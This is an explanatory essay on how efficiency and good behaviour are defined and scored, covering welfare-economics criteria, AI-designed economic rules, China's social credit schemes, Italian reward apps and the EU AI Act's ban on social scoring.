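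Suppose now that the office can afford one of three policies that cost the same. It could fine tenants for noise and late rent and reward those with good records, send everyone warnings, or spend the whole budget on support for the worst-off tenants. The table gives each tenant's well-being score under each policy.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chi | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 4 |
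| Fines and rewards | 3 | 8 | 13 | 24 | 3 |
| Warnings | 5 | 7 | 10 | 22 | 5 |
| Support for the worst-off | 8 | 6 | 9 | 23 | 6 |

A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. If uᵢ stands for person i's well-being, a move from y to x is a Pareto improvement when uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every person and uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for at least one. A situation is Pareto efficient if no available change would be a Pareto improvement.

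Compared with no policy, warnings pass because all three tenants gain a point. Support also passes, since Ana gains four points and the others lose nothing. Fines and rewards fail because Ana drops from 4 to 3. But the office can't use the principle to choose among the three policies. Switching from any one to another makes at least one tenant worse off, so all three are Pareto efficient, including fines and rewards, which harm Ana.

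Most real policies make someone worse off. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* (Choi, 2023) gives the example of a rule that stops a factory owner from dumping toxic waste in a lake. The rule is not a Pareto improvement, however poisonous the waste, because it makes the owner worse off.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

A policy can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, even if some people lose from it. It passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. More formally, a move from y to x passes if some payments between people, with t₁ + … + tₙ = 0, would make x a Pareto improvement on y. The ban on dumping might pass, because the people around the lake might gain enough from clean water to compensate the factory owner.

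If tenants could transfer points of well-being like money, fines and rewards would pass the test when compared with having no policy. Chi could give Ana two of his 13 points, making the scores 5, 8 and 11, which is better for everybody than the 4, 6 and 9 they would have with no policy. But the test doesn't require Chi to give Ana anything, so the office can call fines and rewards efficient even if Ana stays at 3.

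In practice people pay compensation in money, so economists can ask Ana how much would make up for her loss without deciding whether a point of her well-being equals a point of Chi's. Choi explains that many economists prefer the Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks criteria for this reason.

However, the answers can depend on who starts with what, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose the office considers banning music after ten at night. The neighbour would pay up to £20 a month to get the ban, but would want £40 a month to go without it. Ben would pay up to £15 to keep his music, but would want £50 to give it up.

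*The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021) states Kaldor's test and Hicks's test separately. The distinction matters for the ban because the two tests give opposite results. Under Kaldor's test, the supporters of a change must be able to compensate its opponents. The neighbour can offer Ben £20, but Ben wants £50, so the ban fails. Under Hicks's test, a change fails if its opponents could pay its supporters to drop it. Ben can offer £15, but the neighbour wants £40, so the ban passes.

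Two situations can each count as more efficient than the other, a result known as the Scitovsky paradox. Economists can rule this out by amending the definition of efficiency, but then, as Choi notes, they can rank fewer pairs of policies.

### Adding, weighting and putting the worst-off first

A social welfare function avoids some of these gaps by turning everyone's well-being into one number, W, so that the office can rank every policy. The simplest version is the sum:

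W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Under the sum, fines and rewards win with 24. Another version counts only the person who is worst off:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Under this rule support wins, because its lowest score is 6. The rule also has a harsh side. A policy that gave the tenants 5, 50 and 50 would still lose to support, since the gains to Ben and Chi would count for nothing. A third version gives each person a weight:

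W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If Ben and Chi have a weight of 1 and Ana has a weight of w, fines and rewards score 3w + 21 and support scores 8w + 15. Support scores higher when w is above 1.2. An office that believes a point matters slightly more to someone at the bottom would therefore switch to support, even if it still cared about the total.

Warnings are the only policy under which everybody gains, but they never have the highest weighted sum of scores unless someone's weight is negative. Suppose the office chose between the other two policies at random, with a 60% chance of fines and rewards and a 40% chance of support. The tenants' expected scores would be 5, 7.2 and 11.4, each at least as high as the 5, 7 and 10 under warnings. So if no weight is negative, one of the other two policies must have a higher weighted sum than warnings. But with the random choice, Ana would have a 60% chance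 of ending up at 3, and she may prefer the certainty of 5.

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, found a related conflict in a mathematical model of software that shortlists options, such as films or driving routes, for a person to choose from. Users belong to types with different tastes, and they sometimes misjudge what they would like. One possible goal is the highest total welfare, Σ pᵢE[uᵢ(with the software)], where pᵢ is the share of users of type i and E means the expected value. The other goal, which they call uplift, is that every type gains:

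E[uᵢ(with the software)] > E[uᵢ(alone)] for every type i

The software that produces the highest total welfare provably never adds randomness to its shortlist, but in some cases only software with some randomness achieves uplift. A designer who wants to maximise total welfare may therefore have to build a different product from one who wants every group to benefit.

### Does efficiency favour the rich?

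Cost-benefit analysis usually measures gains and losses by what people would pay. An analyst adds up how much each person would pay for a change, or would accept to go without it, and recommends the change if the total is positive. Lawyers and economists call this wealth maximisation. It is one attempt to apply the Kaldor-Hicks test, though a change can increase wealth by this measure without passing the test.

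But a person's willingness to pay also depends on how much money she has. Suppose the office has one set of soundproof windows to install. Ana works nights and would gain two points of well-being from them, but she could pay only £100. Chi would gain half a point and would pay £300. Maximising wealth would mean giving the windows to Chi.

The legal scholar Zachary Liscow argues that this happens generally. In one of his examples, a government that builds parks according to willingness to pay will build more for the rich, even if poorer people would enjoy them just as much. Glick and Lozada go further and argue that every definition of efficiency in economics favours the already wealthy, though to different degrees. That includes the Pareto principle, because it starts from the existing distribution. If the tenants already had 3, 8 and 13, moving to 8, 6 and 9 would not be a Pareto improvement,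 since Ben and Chi would lose.

Glick and Lozada criticise law and economics, a movement whose members want judges to decide cases on grounds of efficiency. Every lawsuit has a winner and a loser, so the Pareto principle can't settle it, and the movement has had to use other tests of efficiency. Glick and Lozada think its members present a political preference for markets as an objective finding. They stress the movement's conservative funders, but a funder's motives can't show whether a test is sound. Their stronger evidence is that the tests give inconsistent results even under the standard assumptions of economic theory.

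Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the usual defence, which is that legal rules should aim only at efficiency and governments should help the poor through taxes and payments. The windows example shows why this is attractive. If Chi gets the windows and the government moves £150 from him to Ana, he has in effect paid £150 for windows worth £300 to him, and she has £150 instead of windows worth £100 to her. Both do better than if the office had given Ana the windows out of sympathy.

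Choi defends efficiency on similar grounds and adds that critics often ignore who pays for a policy. By his figures, the top tenth of American taxpayers paid an average of 21.5% of their income in federal income tax in 2017, while the bottom half paid 4%. A national park could benefit the rich more than the poor and still be a good deal for the poor, because the rich paid for most of it. He also thinks Liscow's definition of bias covers too much. A rule that makes arsonists pay for what they burn would count as biased towards the rich, because the rich own more.

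The reply about parks doesn't help with legal rules, which have no budget, and Choi accepts that critics have raised serious doubts about whether taxes make up for the effects of such rules. Liscow expects that they often won't, because people judge each policy separately. Choi would raise taxes on the rich, and blames the failure to do so on politics rather than on the concept of efficiency. That seems a fair defence of the concept, but it is less reassuring when a landlord or an online platform claims to be efficient. They can't tax the people who gain, so Ana gets neither the windows nor the £150 unless someone else pays her.

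Another objection is that efficiency rests on an unstated value judgement about who should own what to begin with. What people will pay depends on what the law already lets them own. Choi borrows an example from the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy, in which two people are stranded in a desert with one life-saving glass of water. Whoever holds the glass will refuse any offer for it, so wealth maximisation leaves it with whichever person already has it.

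Choi concedes the point for wealth maximisation but argues that Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks comparisons need no special baseline, because they compare two fully described worlds. The example of Ben's music suggests that this is slightly too strong for Kaldor-Hicks, since the verdict on the ban depended on who had to pay whom. It is easier to accept Choi's more modest claim that an analyst can hold other laws fixed, work out the costs and benefits of one new rule and treat the result as a rough guide to well-being, which she should discard if it is a poor one.

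### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen proved that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom, although few people would object to a change that everybody wants. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with choices that society should leave to the individual whatever the majority thinks, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

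Sen considers any method that turns individual preferences into a social choice, and sets three conditions. The method must work whatever preferences people have. If everyone prefers x to y, the method must rank x above y. And at least two people must each have some private matter on which their own preference settles the social ranking of at least one pair of options.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd man. Either of them might read it, or neither might. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because the prude's discomfort would amuse him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last choice is for nobody to read it.

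| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether each man reads the book is his own business, so society must follow the prude in ranking "nobody" above "prude", and the lewd man in ranking "lewd man" above "nobody". Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man did, so by the Pareto principle society must rank "prude" above "lewd man". The three rankings form a circle, so whichever option society picks, one of these conditions implies that another option is better.

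The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. A housing office could have the same problem if it counted everything that tenants want. Ana's neighbours might dislike her keeping her curtains closed all day, and together they might be willing to pay more to have them open than she would pay to keep them closed. If the office included those preferences in a cost-benefit analysis, the result would support interfering with a choice that is plainly hers.

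An office could leave out preferences about other people's private lives, but somebody would have to decide which preferences those are. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of the paradox in the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is free when nobody else has the power to interfere with them at will. It also argues that limiting the preferences people may have is not an easy way to avoid the paradox.

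The two men could instead agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd man won't. Both prefer this to what happens if they are left free to choose, which is that the lewd man reads it. But someone would have to check that the prude kept to the agreement. Society could also protect private choices first and apply the Pareto principle only to what remains. It would then sometimes have to accept an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative, which seems reasonable if it means people are left alone.

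### Software that designs economic rules

Several research teams have used reinforcement learning to design economic rules, and each had to choose an objective for the software. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher rewards.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, applied the method to income tax. Their main experiments had no human participants. Four or ten simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses over ten tax years. Each worker learned to maximise its own utility:

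u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L

Here C is the worker's money, L is its labour, and η controls how quickly extra money loses its value. A second program, the planner, set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shared the revenue equally. The planner's objective was either equality multiplied by productivity or an average of the workers' utilities that gave more weight to workers with lower incomes before tax.

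Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, a simplified version of American federal tax and no tax at all. With four workers, the planner beat Saez's formula by about 12% on equality times productivity and 8% on weighted utility. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The planner achieved these gains even though high earners learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax. The ranking of the existing taxes also depended on the objective, as Saez's formula always beat the American schedule on weighted utility but often scored lower on equality times productivity.

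Multiplying equality by productivity sets a rate of exchange between them. In an earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no tax. Since 1.47 × 0.89 is about 1.31, the product rose by about 31%. By this measure, the same loss of productivity would have been worthwhile for any gain in equality above about 12%. Someone who cared more about poverty or growth could reasonably want a different rate.

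Equality times productivity also leaves out effort. The simulated workers disliked labour, but this objective did not reward the planner for reducing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage depends on the welfare function and on the absence of responses that the simulation doesn't model. The workers could not move abroad, for example. Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for use as real policy.

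In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained software to win votes, as a way to try to avoid choosing an economic objective. In their online game, four players received coins in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then determined how to share it. One player always received ten coins a round, and the other three each received ten or fewer.

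Suppose the richer player has ten coins and contributes five, and the other three have two each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. A strictly egalitarian rule gives each player 4.4. A libertarian rule returns each contribution with its growth, so the richer player gets 8 and the others get 3.2 each. A third rule, which the researchers call liberal egalitarian, pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins they contributed. It gives the richer player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. The richer player then loses about half of what he put in and may stop contributing.

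The researchers trained neural networks on data from earlier games to play and vote like people, and then trained the rule-making software to win those simulated votes. They tested its rule on 2,508 new human players. Each player tried the software's rule and one of the three rules above, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The software's rule won 66.2% of votes against the egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it had no clear advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

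The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. The team also trained 61 former players to share out the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 63.3% of a new group preferred the software's rule to theirs.

Votes don't measure how strongly people feel. A rule that slightly pleases three players and ruins the fourth wins by three votes to one, and in the housing example Ben and Chi would outvote Ana and choose fines. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call the "tyranny of the majority", and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. The problem was less acute in their game because the majority was also the poorer group. They present the method as a way to develop policies that elected officials would then decide on, and reject the idea that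 their results support government by AI.

In a later study of a shared resource, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) replaced votes with earnings as the software's objective, measured as the total that all players kept over the whole game. Four players depended on a pool of 200 units. In each round a rule gave them units from the pool, and they chose how many to return and kept the rest as earnings. Returned units grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit. The game ended if the pool ran out.

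The first experiment involved 640 people in groups of four. When a rule gave everyone equal amounts, players could keep their units and rely on others to refill the pool, and only 5% of groups still had a pool after 40 rounds. When units were given in proportion to what each person had just returned, 60% of games lasted, but none still had all four players. Anyone who returned nothing in one round got nothing in the next, and so had nothing to return.

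Players earned about two and a half times as much in total under the software's rule as under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. About 65% of games lasted, and all four players were still active in just over half of those. The software tended to cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

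The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated this pattern:

allocation = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of the last returns), where w = (R/200)²²

R is the number of units in the pool. When the pool is full, w is 1 and every player gets the same amount. At 180 units, w is about 0.1, so the allocation depends mostly on what each player returned. In a second experiment, players' earnings under this rule did not differ reliably from those under the software, and there was more equality. The team then retrained the software on the new data, and the new version earned players more in total than the simple rule did, but again with less equality.

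Players preferred the simple rule, although it produced a lower total. They judged it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. The objective included none of these qualities. If the team had still been training software to win votes, as in 2022, the simple rule might well have won.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers explained the simple rule to players but told them only that the software was designed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may therefore have preferred the simple rule partly because it was explained to them. An organisation that uses software too complicated to explain would face the same disadvantage, however much money the software made for people.

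## What counts as good behaviour, and what happens when it is scored

The software in Koster and colleagues' games could easily recognise good behaviour because the players' only important choice was how many units to return. In ordinary life people do many different things, and they may call an act good because it is lawful, follows local custom, helps other people, obeys someone in authority, or shows a virtue such as honesty or courage.

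These meanings often lead to the same judgement. A driver who stops for a pedestrian, for example, behaves well by all of them. But they lead to different judgements of an act such as petitioning an official. In China, people with a grievance may legally petition their local government, although local officials often discourage it. Suppose a farmer believes her county paid too little for her land. She goes to the petition office every week, and the staff have asked her to stop.

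| Meaning of "good" | Is the farmer behaving well? |
|---|---|
| Lawful | Yes, because the law allows petitions |
| Customary | No, if her neighbours think people should settle disputes quietly |
| Helpful to others | Yes, if other farmers also get more money as a result |
| Obedient | No, because officials have told her to stop |
| Virtuous | It depends on whether she acts from courage or from spite |

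An office that logs her visits can easily check whether she broke a law or ignored an instruction. Applying the other meanings of good behaviour would require information about the neighbours' customs, the effects on other farmers or her motives, which offices rarely record. A system that runs on official records will therefore tend to measure legality and obedience, even if its designers wanted to measure virtue.

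### The rules of Meritown

Some Chinese cities have tried to cover all of these meanings with one score. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied one of them in *Trusting by Numbers* (2024). Meritown, their pseudonym for the city, has about a million inhabitants, lies in northeast China and serves as a national model. Their main source was the city's 2019 regulation on social credit, the Chinese term for schemes that record how trustworthy people and companies are. They also read 45 other policy documents, observed three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, summarises their findings in *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*.

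Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points. The regulation contains 389 rules, of which 124 reward good behaviour and 265 punish bad behaviour. The city sorts people into eight levels, from AAA to D. People at the top get benefits such as discounts on heating bills, while the police monitor people at the bottom. Agencies such as the traffic police and banks supply some of the data, and staff of village and residential committees report everyday conduct, such as how people dispose of rubbish. Residents can appeal against their scores online.

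Liu and Rona-Tas checked two legal databases and found that the law already punished 66% of the offences. With the remaining penalties, about 90 of the 265, the local government extends its authority into moral and social matters that the law does not cover.

Another 71 "severe" offences, such as a drunk-driving conviction, lower a person's level immediately. Their overlap with existing law is greater, at 83%. Political conduct is the largest category, at about a quarter of the severe offences, and two thirds of the political offences involve petitioning. The farmer could therefore drop a level for something the law allows. In her case, Meritown has defined good behaviour as obedience rather than legality.

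The city can also quickly change what counts as good behaviour. It added rewards for volunteering when it wanted more civic engagement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it began deducting 10 points for not wearing a mask and awarding 100 for helping with disease control. This lets officials respond to an emergency without waiting for a new law, but residents lose some of the protection that a slower process would give them.

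Meritown watches its own employees more closely than anyone else. Government staff can lose points for playing cards at work or showing a bad attitude to the public. They also have to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 they have been able to do so only by volunteering. A clerk who volunteers for this reason does help people, but nobody can infer from her hours that she is generous. (Some people may also come to want the points for their own sake.)

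The record also gives an incomplete picture of how people behave. Liu's dissertation on the same city, *Governing Everything*, reports that agencies collect data only from specific groups and for selective purposes. Officials need evidence that they govern well, which shapes what staff write down. The dissertation compares the resulting data to a zoo, a controlled environment that lacks the complexity of the wild. If recorded good deeds go up in Meritown, residents may be behaving better, or staff may be recording more good deeds.

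### One scale for unlike acts

A Meritown score is a sum:

score = 1,000 + points earned − points lost

Adding all the points into one score sets how much each act on the list counts relative to every other, even acts that few people would think of comparing. In SCCEI's example, a person gains 50 points for 300 hours of volunteer work and loses 50 for abusing a family member. Someone who does both ends up back at 1,000, the same score as someone who has done neither.

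SCCEI also gives a second rate for volunteering, 2 points for every 10 hours. At that rate, offsetting the abuse takes 250 hours, slightly fewer than the 300 needed at the first rate. The table applies the second rate to some other penalties.

| Act | Points | Hours of volunteering needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 | 50 |
| A public school teacher working as a private tutor | −20 | 100 |
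| Abusing a family member | −50 | 250 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 | 250 |

Under Meritown's scoring, a bankruptcy counts as being as bad as abusing a relative, and the abuse counts as exactly five times as bad as not wearing a mask. It seems unlikely that anyone there deliberately reached these judgements, but the numbers imply them even if nobody believes them.

Meritown's problem comes mainly from letting good deeds offset offences, rather than from scoring unlike acts on one scale. A defender of the scale could fairly point out that every legal system compares unlike acts. Courts may impose the same £500 fine for speeding and for dumping rubbish, and nobody concludes that the two offences are alike. However, the speeding driver can't cancel her fine by showing how much she has given to charity. In Meritown, the abused relative gains nothing from the volunteering, which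 usually helps someone else, just as the losers under the Kaldor-Hicks test may get no compensation.

A person can object to Meritown's arithmetic without holding, as some philosophers do, that certain values have no common measure. She could believe that volunteering and abuse can be compared and still deny that volunteering makes up for abuse. A city could meet this objection by keeping separate accounts for different kinds of conduct, or by making some offences impossible to offset. Meritown partly meets it already, since a severe offence lowers a person's level directly as well as adding to a sum.

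Combining everything into one number also loses information. An official who sees a score of 950 can't tell whether the person is an abuser or a bankrupt. A court would ask about the person's intent and the circumstances. Cheung and Chen, in *From Datafication to Data State*, list judging people out of context among the inherent defects of Chinese social credit.

Like a social credit score, drivers' penalty points add up different offences. But those offences all bear on whether someone drives safely, and the points affect them as a driver. According to a contributor to GLOBALCIT's *The Chinese Social Credit System*, an online debate among scholars, a social credit score differs because it combines many kinds of behaviour into a judgement of someone's character over time, and applies to them as a citizen.

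Residents would have unequal chances to earn points even if Meritown had chosen sensible numbers. According to SCCEI, rural residents face 28% of penalties and get 6% of reward opportunities, while urban residents face 12% of penalties and get 48% of reward opportunities. These percentages presumably refer to rules aimed at particular groups, because 81% of the reward rules and 67% of the penalties apply to everybody. Government workers also have more ways to earn points than ordinary citizens, who mostly depend on small rewards for activities like volunteering. A farmer and an office worker could be equally considerate and honest and still finish the year at different levels.

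### How much of China keeps a score

In China, the term "social credit" covers blacklists for serious violations of the law, a government system of financial credit reports, commercial credit scores from technology companies, and city schemes like Meritown's. The government does not give every citizen a single score calculated by computer, although many people outside China believe it does. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, writing for GLOBALCIT, notes that neither the national plan that launched social credit nor any other high-level legal document on it mentions such a score. Only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had a city scheme, according to SCCEI, and Meritown's tracked the widest range of behaviour.

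Much of the technology is also simpler than people imagine. Meritown relied more on written rules and reports from local staff than on artificial intelligence. *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China* describes some parts of social credit as traditional data entry aided by a messaging app. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German research institute MERICS, found that official talk of digitalisation could mean anything from uploading spreadsheets to analysing big data. Some schemes are more mathematical. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes two cities that calculate scores from 0 to 1,000 with models like those banks use for credit scores. A person's standing with the law counts most in these models, so their definition of good behaviour is narrower than Meritown's.

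The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* reports from Rongcheng, a coastal city with more than 200 ways to gain or lose points. Residents gain points for donating blood or attracting investment to the city, and lose them for breaking traffic rules. In one village, littering or neglecting elderly parents costs points, and high scorers get more rice, cooking oil and cash. The villagers' achievements appear as red stars and flags on a public noticeboard. But in the city centre, a fifteen-minute drive away, most people in the street hadn't heard of their score after seven years of official promotion, so it is unlikely to make them behave better.

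The State Council, China's cabinet, has since made it harder for cities and other lower-level authorities to decide which behaviour qualifies as credit information, as Pekingnology's *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse* explains. The article suggests that rules written by ministries or provincial governments may no longer be a sufficient basis for such decisions. This moves the definition of good behaviour back towards obeying the law. In early 2025 the government also published 23 guidelines on social credit, according to the Vietnamese news report *Được khen trên bảng LED hay bị cấm lên tàu cao tốc*, published by Soha. Under these guidelines, agencies should share more data with one another but restrict access to personal information to what is necessary.

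### The case for social credit

Supporters of social credit usually justify it by pointing to a lack of trust. China has over 50 million businesses trading with 1.4 billion people, often through online platforms, and it lacks a long tradition of institutions that help strangers trust each other. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that the system's main aim is to make social and economic life more reliable by showing who keeps their promises. On this view, good behaviour mostly means honest dealing, which people with very different moral outlooks could support.

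Chinese courts blacklist people who ignore their judgments, which restricts what those people can do. Enforcing a court's decision is easier to defend than punishing someone for petitioning. Vice reports that the country's supreme court credited the restrictions with getting some 7.5 million people to comply with court orders. But the court was judging its own policy, and the figure doesn't show how many of these people would have complied anyway.

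Philosophers have defended scoring too. Jens van 't Klooster's *Rewarding Virtuous Citizens*, published on Verfassungsblog, imagines a man whose rating is low because of traffic violations, missed loan repayments, a divorce and clipping his nails in public. Few people would think it fair to ban him from flying. Van 't Klooster then asks whether critics have examined the alternatives as carefully, since Western societies usually leave such decisions to the market. In an online debate whose contributors included Tamir and Joppke, he also called social credit a promising way to improve distributive justice. Prices also keep poor people off planes, and a person can perhaps change her conduct more easily than her income.

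The argument is right that a world without scores isn't automatically fair, but it is weaker as a defence of the schemes that exist. In Meritown, people in the countryside have fewer chances to earn rewards, so scoring conduct has worsened an inequality instead of correcting it. Unlike a shop selling plane tickets, an authority that rations benefits by conduct also has to decide what good conduct is.

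*China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) reports high approval of the systems across all groups, strongest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban residents. Kostka attributes this stronger approval to these groups seeing the systems as a source of benefits and honest dealing rather than a threat to privacy. The Meritown study suggests that urban residents may also approve more because they get more of the rewards.

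Support also depends on what people know. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, ran an experiment with 750 college students in three regions. Students who learned that the state could use the system for repression supported it significantly less, and SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports the drop as 12%. Telling students that the system helps maintain social order did not increase their support. They may have known that already, because most of the 650 state media reports that the researchers analysed stressed social order, and only 2.8% contained anything negative.

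Xu and colleagues also surveyed 2,028 internet users across the country and found more support among those who had learned about the system from state media. This result is less conclusive than the experiment, because people who follow state media may have trusted the government more to begin with.

A later study by Ping Xu, Brian Krueger and Marc Hutchison found that opinions depend on both which behaviour the system monitors and how the media present it, according to their university's announcement, *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (URI, 2026). Someone might support the state scoring fraud but not petitions, so a single approval figure for "social credit" can't show which definition of good behaviour respondents have in mind.

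### From past conduct to predicted conduct

Meritown mostly scores things that people have already done. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, warned in an October 2026 article that artificial intelligence could change this, according to the news agency IANS. Software could turn people's online and offline activities into scores, use the scores to predict what they will do, and help officials act on the predictions. Poor data or a badly designed model would then produce unfair results, and a tool for managing risk could become a tool for surveillance. A low rating might not formally take away a person's rights, but it could affect how hospitals, lenders and government offices treat them.

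The main danger, according to a Russian report on the article, *Учёные предупредили, что ИИ может превратить социальный рейтинг Китая в систему слежки* (2026), is that an algorithm could put people in a high-risk group even if they had done nothing wrong. They might face extra checks or restrictions without knowing why.

Scoring people on predicted behaviour would change what counts as good behaviour. Suppose the housing office finds that tenants who change jobs often and pay rent late in the day are more likely to make noise. Ben does both but has never disturbed anyone. He can keep a good score by staying quiet if the office scores actual noise, but staying quiet may not help him much if it scores predicted noise, because his resemblance to other tenants lowers his score.

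Lin also sees benefits, because officials could identify needs earlier and distribute resources better. He cites a platform in Anhui province that uses shared data to find people on low incomes who may need help. Whether people welcome a prediction depends partly on what officials do with it, since few people would object to an offer of support as strongly as to a police visit.

He is warning about what might happen, and gives no evidence that China plans a national score based on artificial intelligence. But Chinese institutions have proposed many predictive policing systems, according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). One patent describes software that would combine data from sound sensors, cameras and official reports to alert the police as soon as an incident began to develop.

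### Rewards in two Italian cities

European cities have also tried to reward good behaviour. In March 2022 Bologna announced the Smart Citizen Wallet, an app it planned to introduce that autumn. The European Conservative reports that residents would collect points for "virtuous behavior" if they recycled, took public transport, used energy carefully or avoided fines. Jungle World, a left-wing German weekly, gives a similar list. A city official compared the scheme to a supermarket's loyalty points and stressed that joining would be voluntary.

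The wallet differs from Meritown's scheme in that joining was to be voluntary, the announcement promised rewards and no penalties, and the list left out politics and family life. But Bologna would still have had to define good behaviour, and its definition would suit some residents better than others. For example, Ana works nights, when there may be no bus, while Chi could earn points for low energy use that has nothing to do with virtue. Jungle World raises the concern that a bonus system could increase social discrimination for this kind of reason.

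The line between a reward and a penalty is also unclear. If most residents collect a discount and Ana doesn't, whether the city has harmed her depends on the baseline. She has lost nothing compared with having no wallet, but she pays more than her neighbours.

A scheme in Fidenza, a smaller city in the same region, is closer to the invented housing office. The city planned a loyalty card for public housing tenants, with points that depended on how they behaved as tenants. LabParlamento's *Cittadinanza a punti* reports that Italy's data protection authority opened inquiries into both the card and Bologna's wallet. A tenant who depends on the city for her home is less able to refuse a card than a shopper who can go to another supermarket.

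The authority also asked about another project in Bologna, which offered residents prizes from private companies in return for data on how they travelled. Citino, in *Cittadinanza a punti e social scoring*, argues that a citizen's consent is not a sufficient legal basis for such a project. Vigorito (2023) uses the Italian inquiries and newer European laws to look for a boundary between encouraging active citizenship and scoring citizens. One of these laws bans some forms of social scoring.

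### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain practices, including social scoring. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, included social scoring in its first draft in April 2021 (Kuo, *Social Credit System in China*, 2024). The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the text. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the text means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

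The ban on social scoring, Article 5(1)(c), applies only if several conditions are all met. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* covers each one. For example, suppose the housing office is in the EU and wants to score its tenants.

The first condition of the ban is that an organisation sells, introduces or uses an AI system, so both the company that supplies the software and the office that uses it can break the rule. The ban still applies when a person takes part in the decision, if the software's output plays a "sufficiently important role". A clerk who adds up points from a printed table isn't using AI, so a scheme like Meritown's could fall outside the ban if it ran on paper rules and staff reports, even with the same effects on residents. Data protection law could still apply.

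The system must also evaluate or classify people or groups "over a certain period of time". The result can be a number, a ranking or a label. An isolated rating normally isn't enough, but records of Ben's conduct over six months probably would be. The Commission gives the example of a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors monitor people for a time to assess whether they might abscond.

The next condition is that the evaluation uses "social behaviour" or personal characteristics. The Commission interprets social behaviour broadly enough to include volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. The personal characteristics can be known, inferred or predicted, so this part of the text would cover Lin's worry about people who have done nothing wrong.

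The ban applies only if the score also leads, or could lead, to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. "Detrimental" treatment involves some harm, while "unfavourable" treatment only means that a person is treated less well than others, for example when an inspector singles her out for checks. The ban still applies if the office buys the score from another company, because it covers scores that one organisation produces and another uses.

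Finally, the treatment must meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that it takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The contexts are unrelated if the office uses tenants' social media posts to decide who gets a repair first, but not if it uses noise complaints to decide whom to warn about noise. The second condition is that the treatment is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity. Evicting Ben for one loud party would probably meet this condition, even though the data and the decision both concern his tenancy.

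*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, collects the Commission's examples. A tax office would fail the first test if it chose people for inspection based on their social habits and internet connections. An insurer might also fail it if it used spending data from a bank to refuse life insurance. An authority could fail the second test by treating people on child benefit as likely fraudsters because of their low income or nationality. A government would fail both if it rated citizens on their friendships, purchases and whether they paid bills on time, and then restricted their access to jobs or travel.

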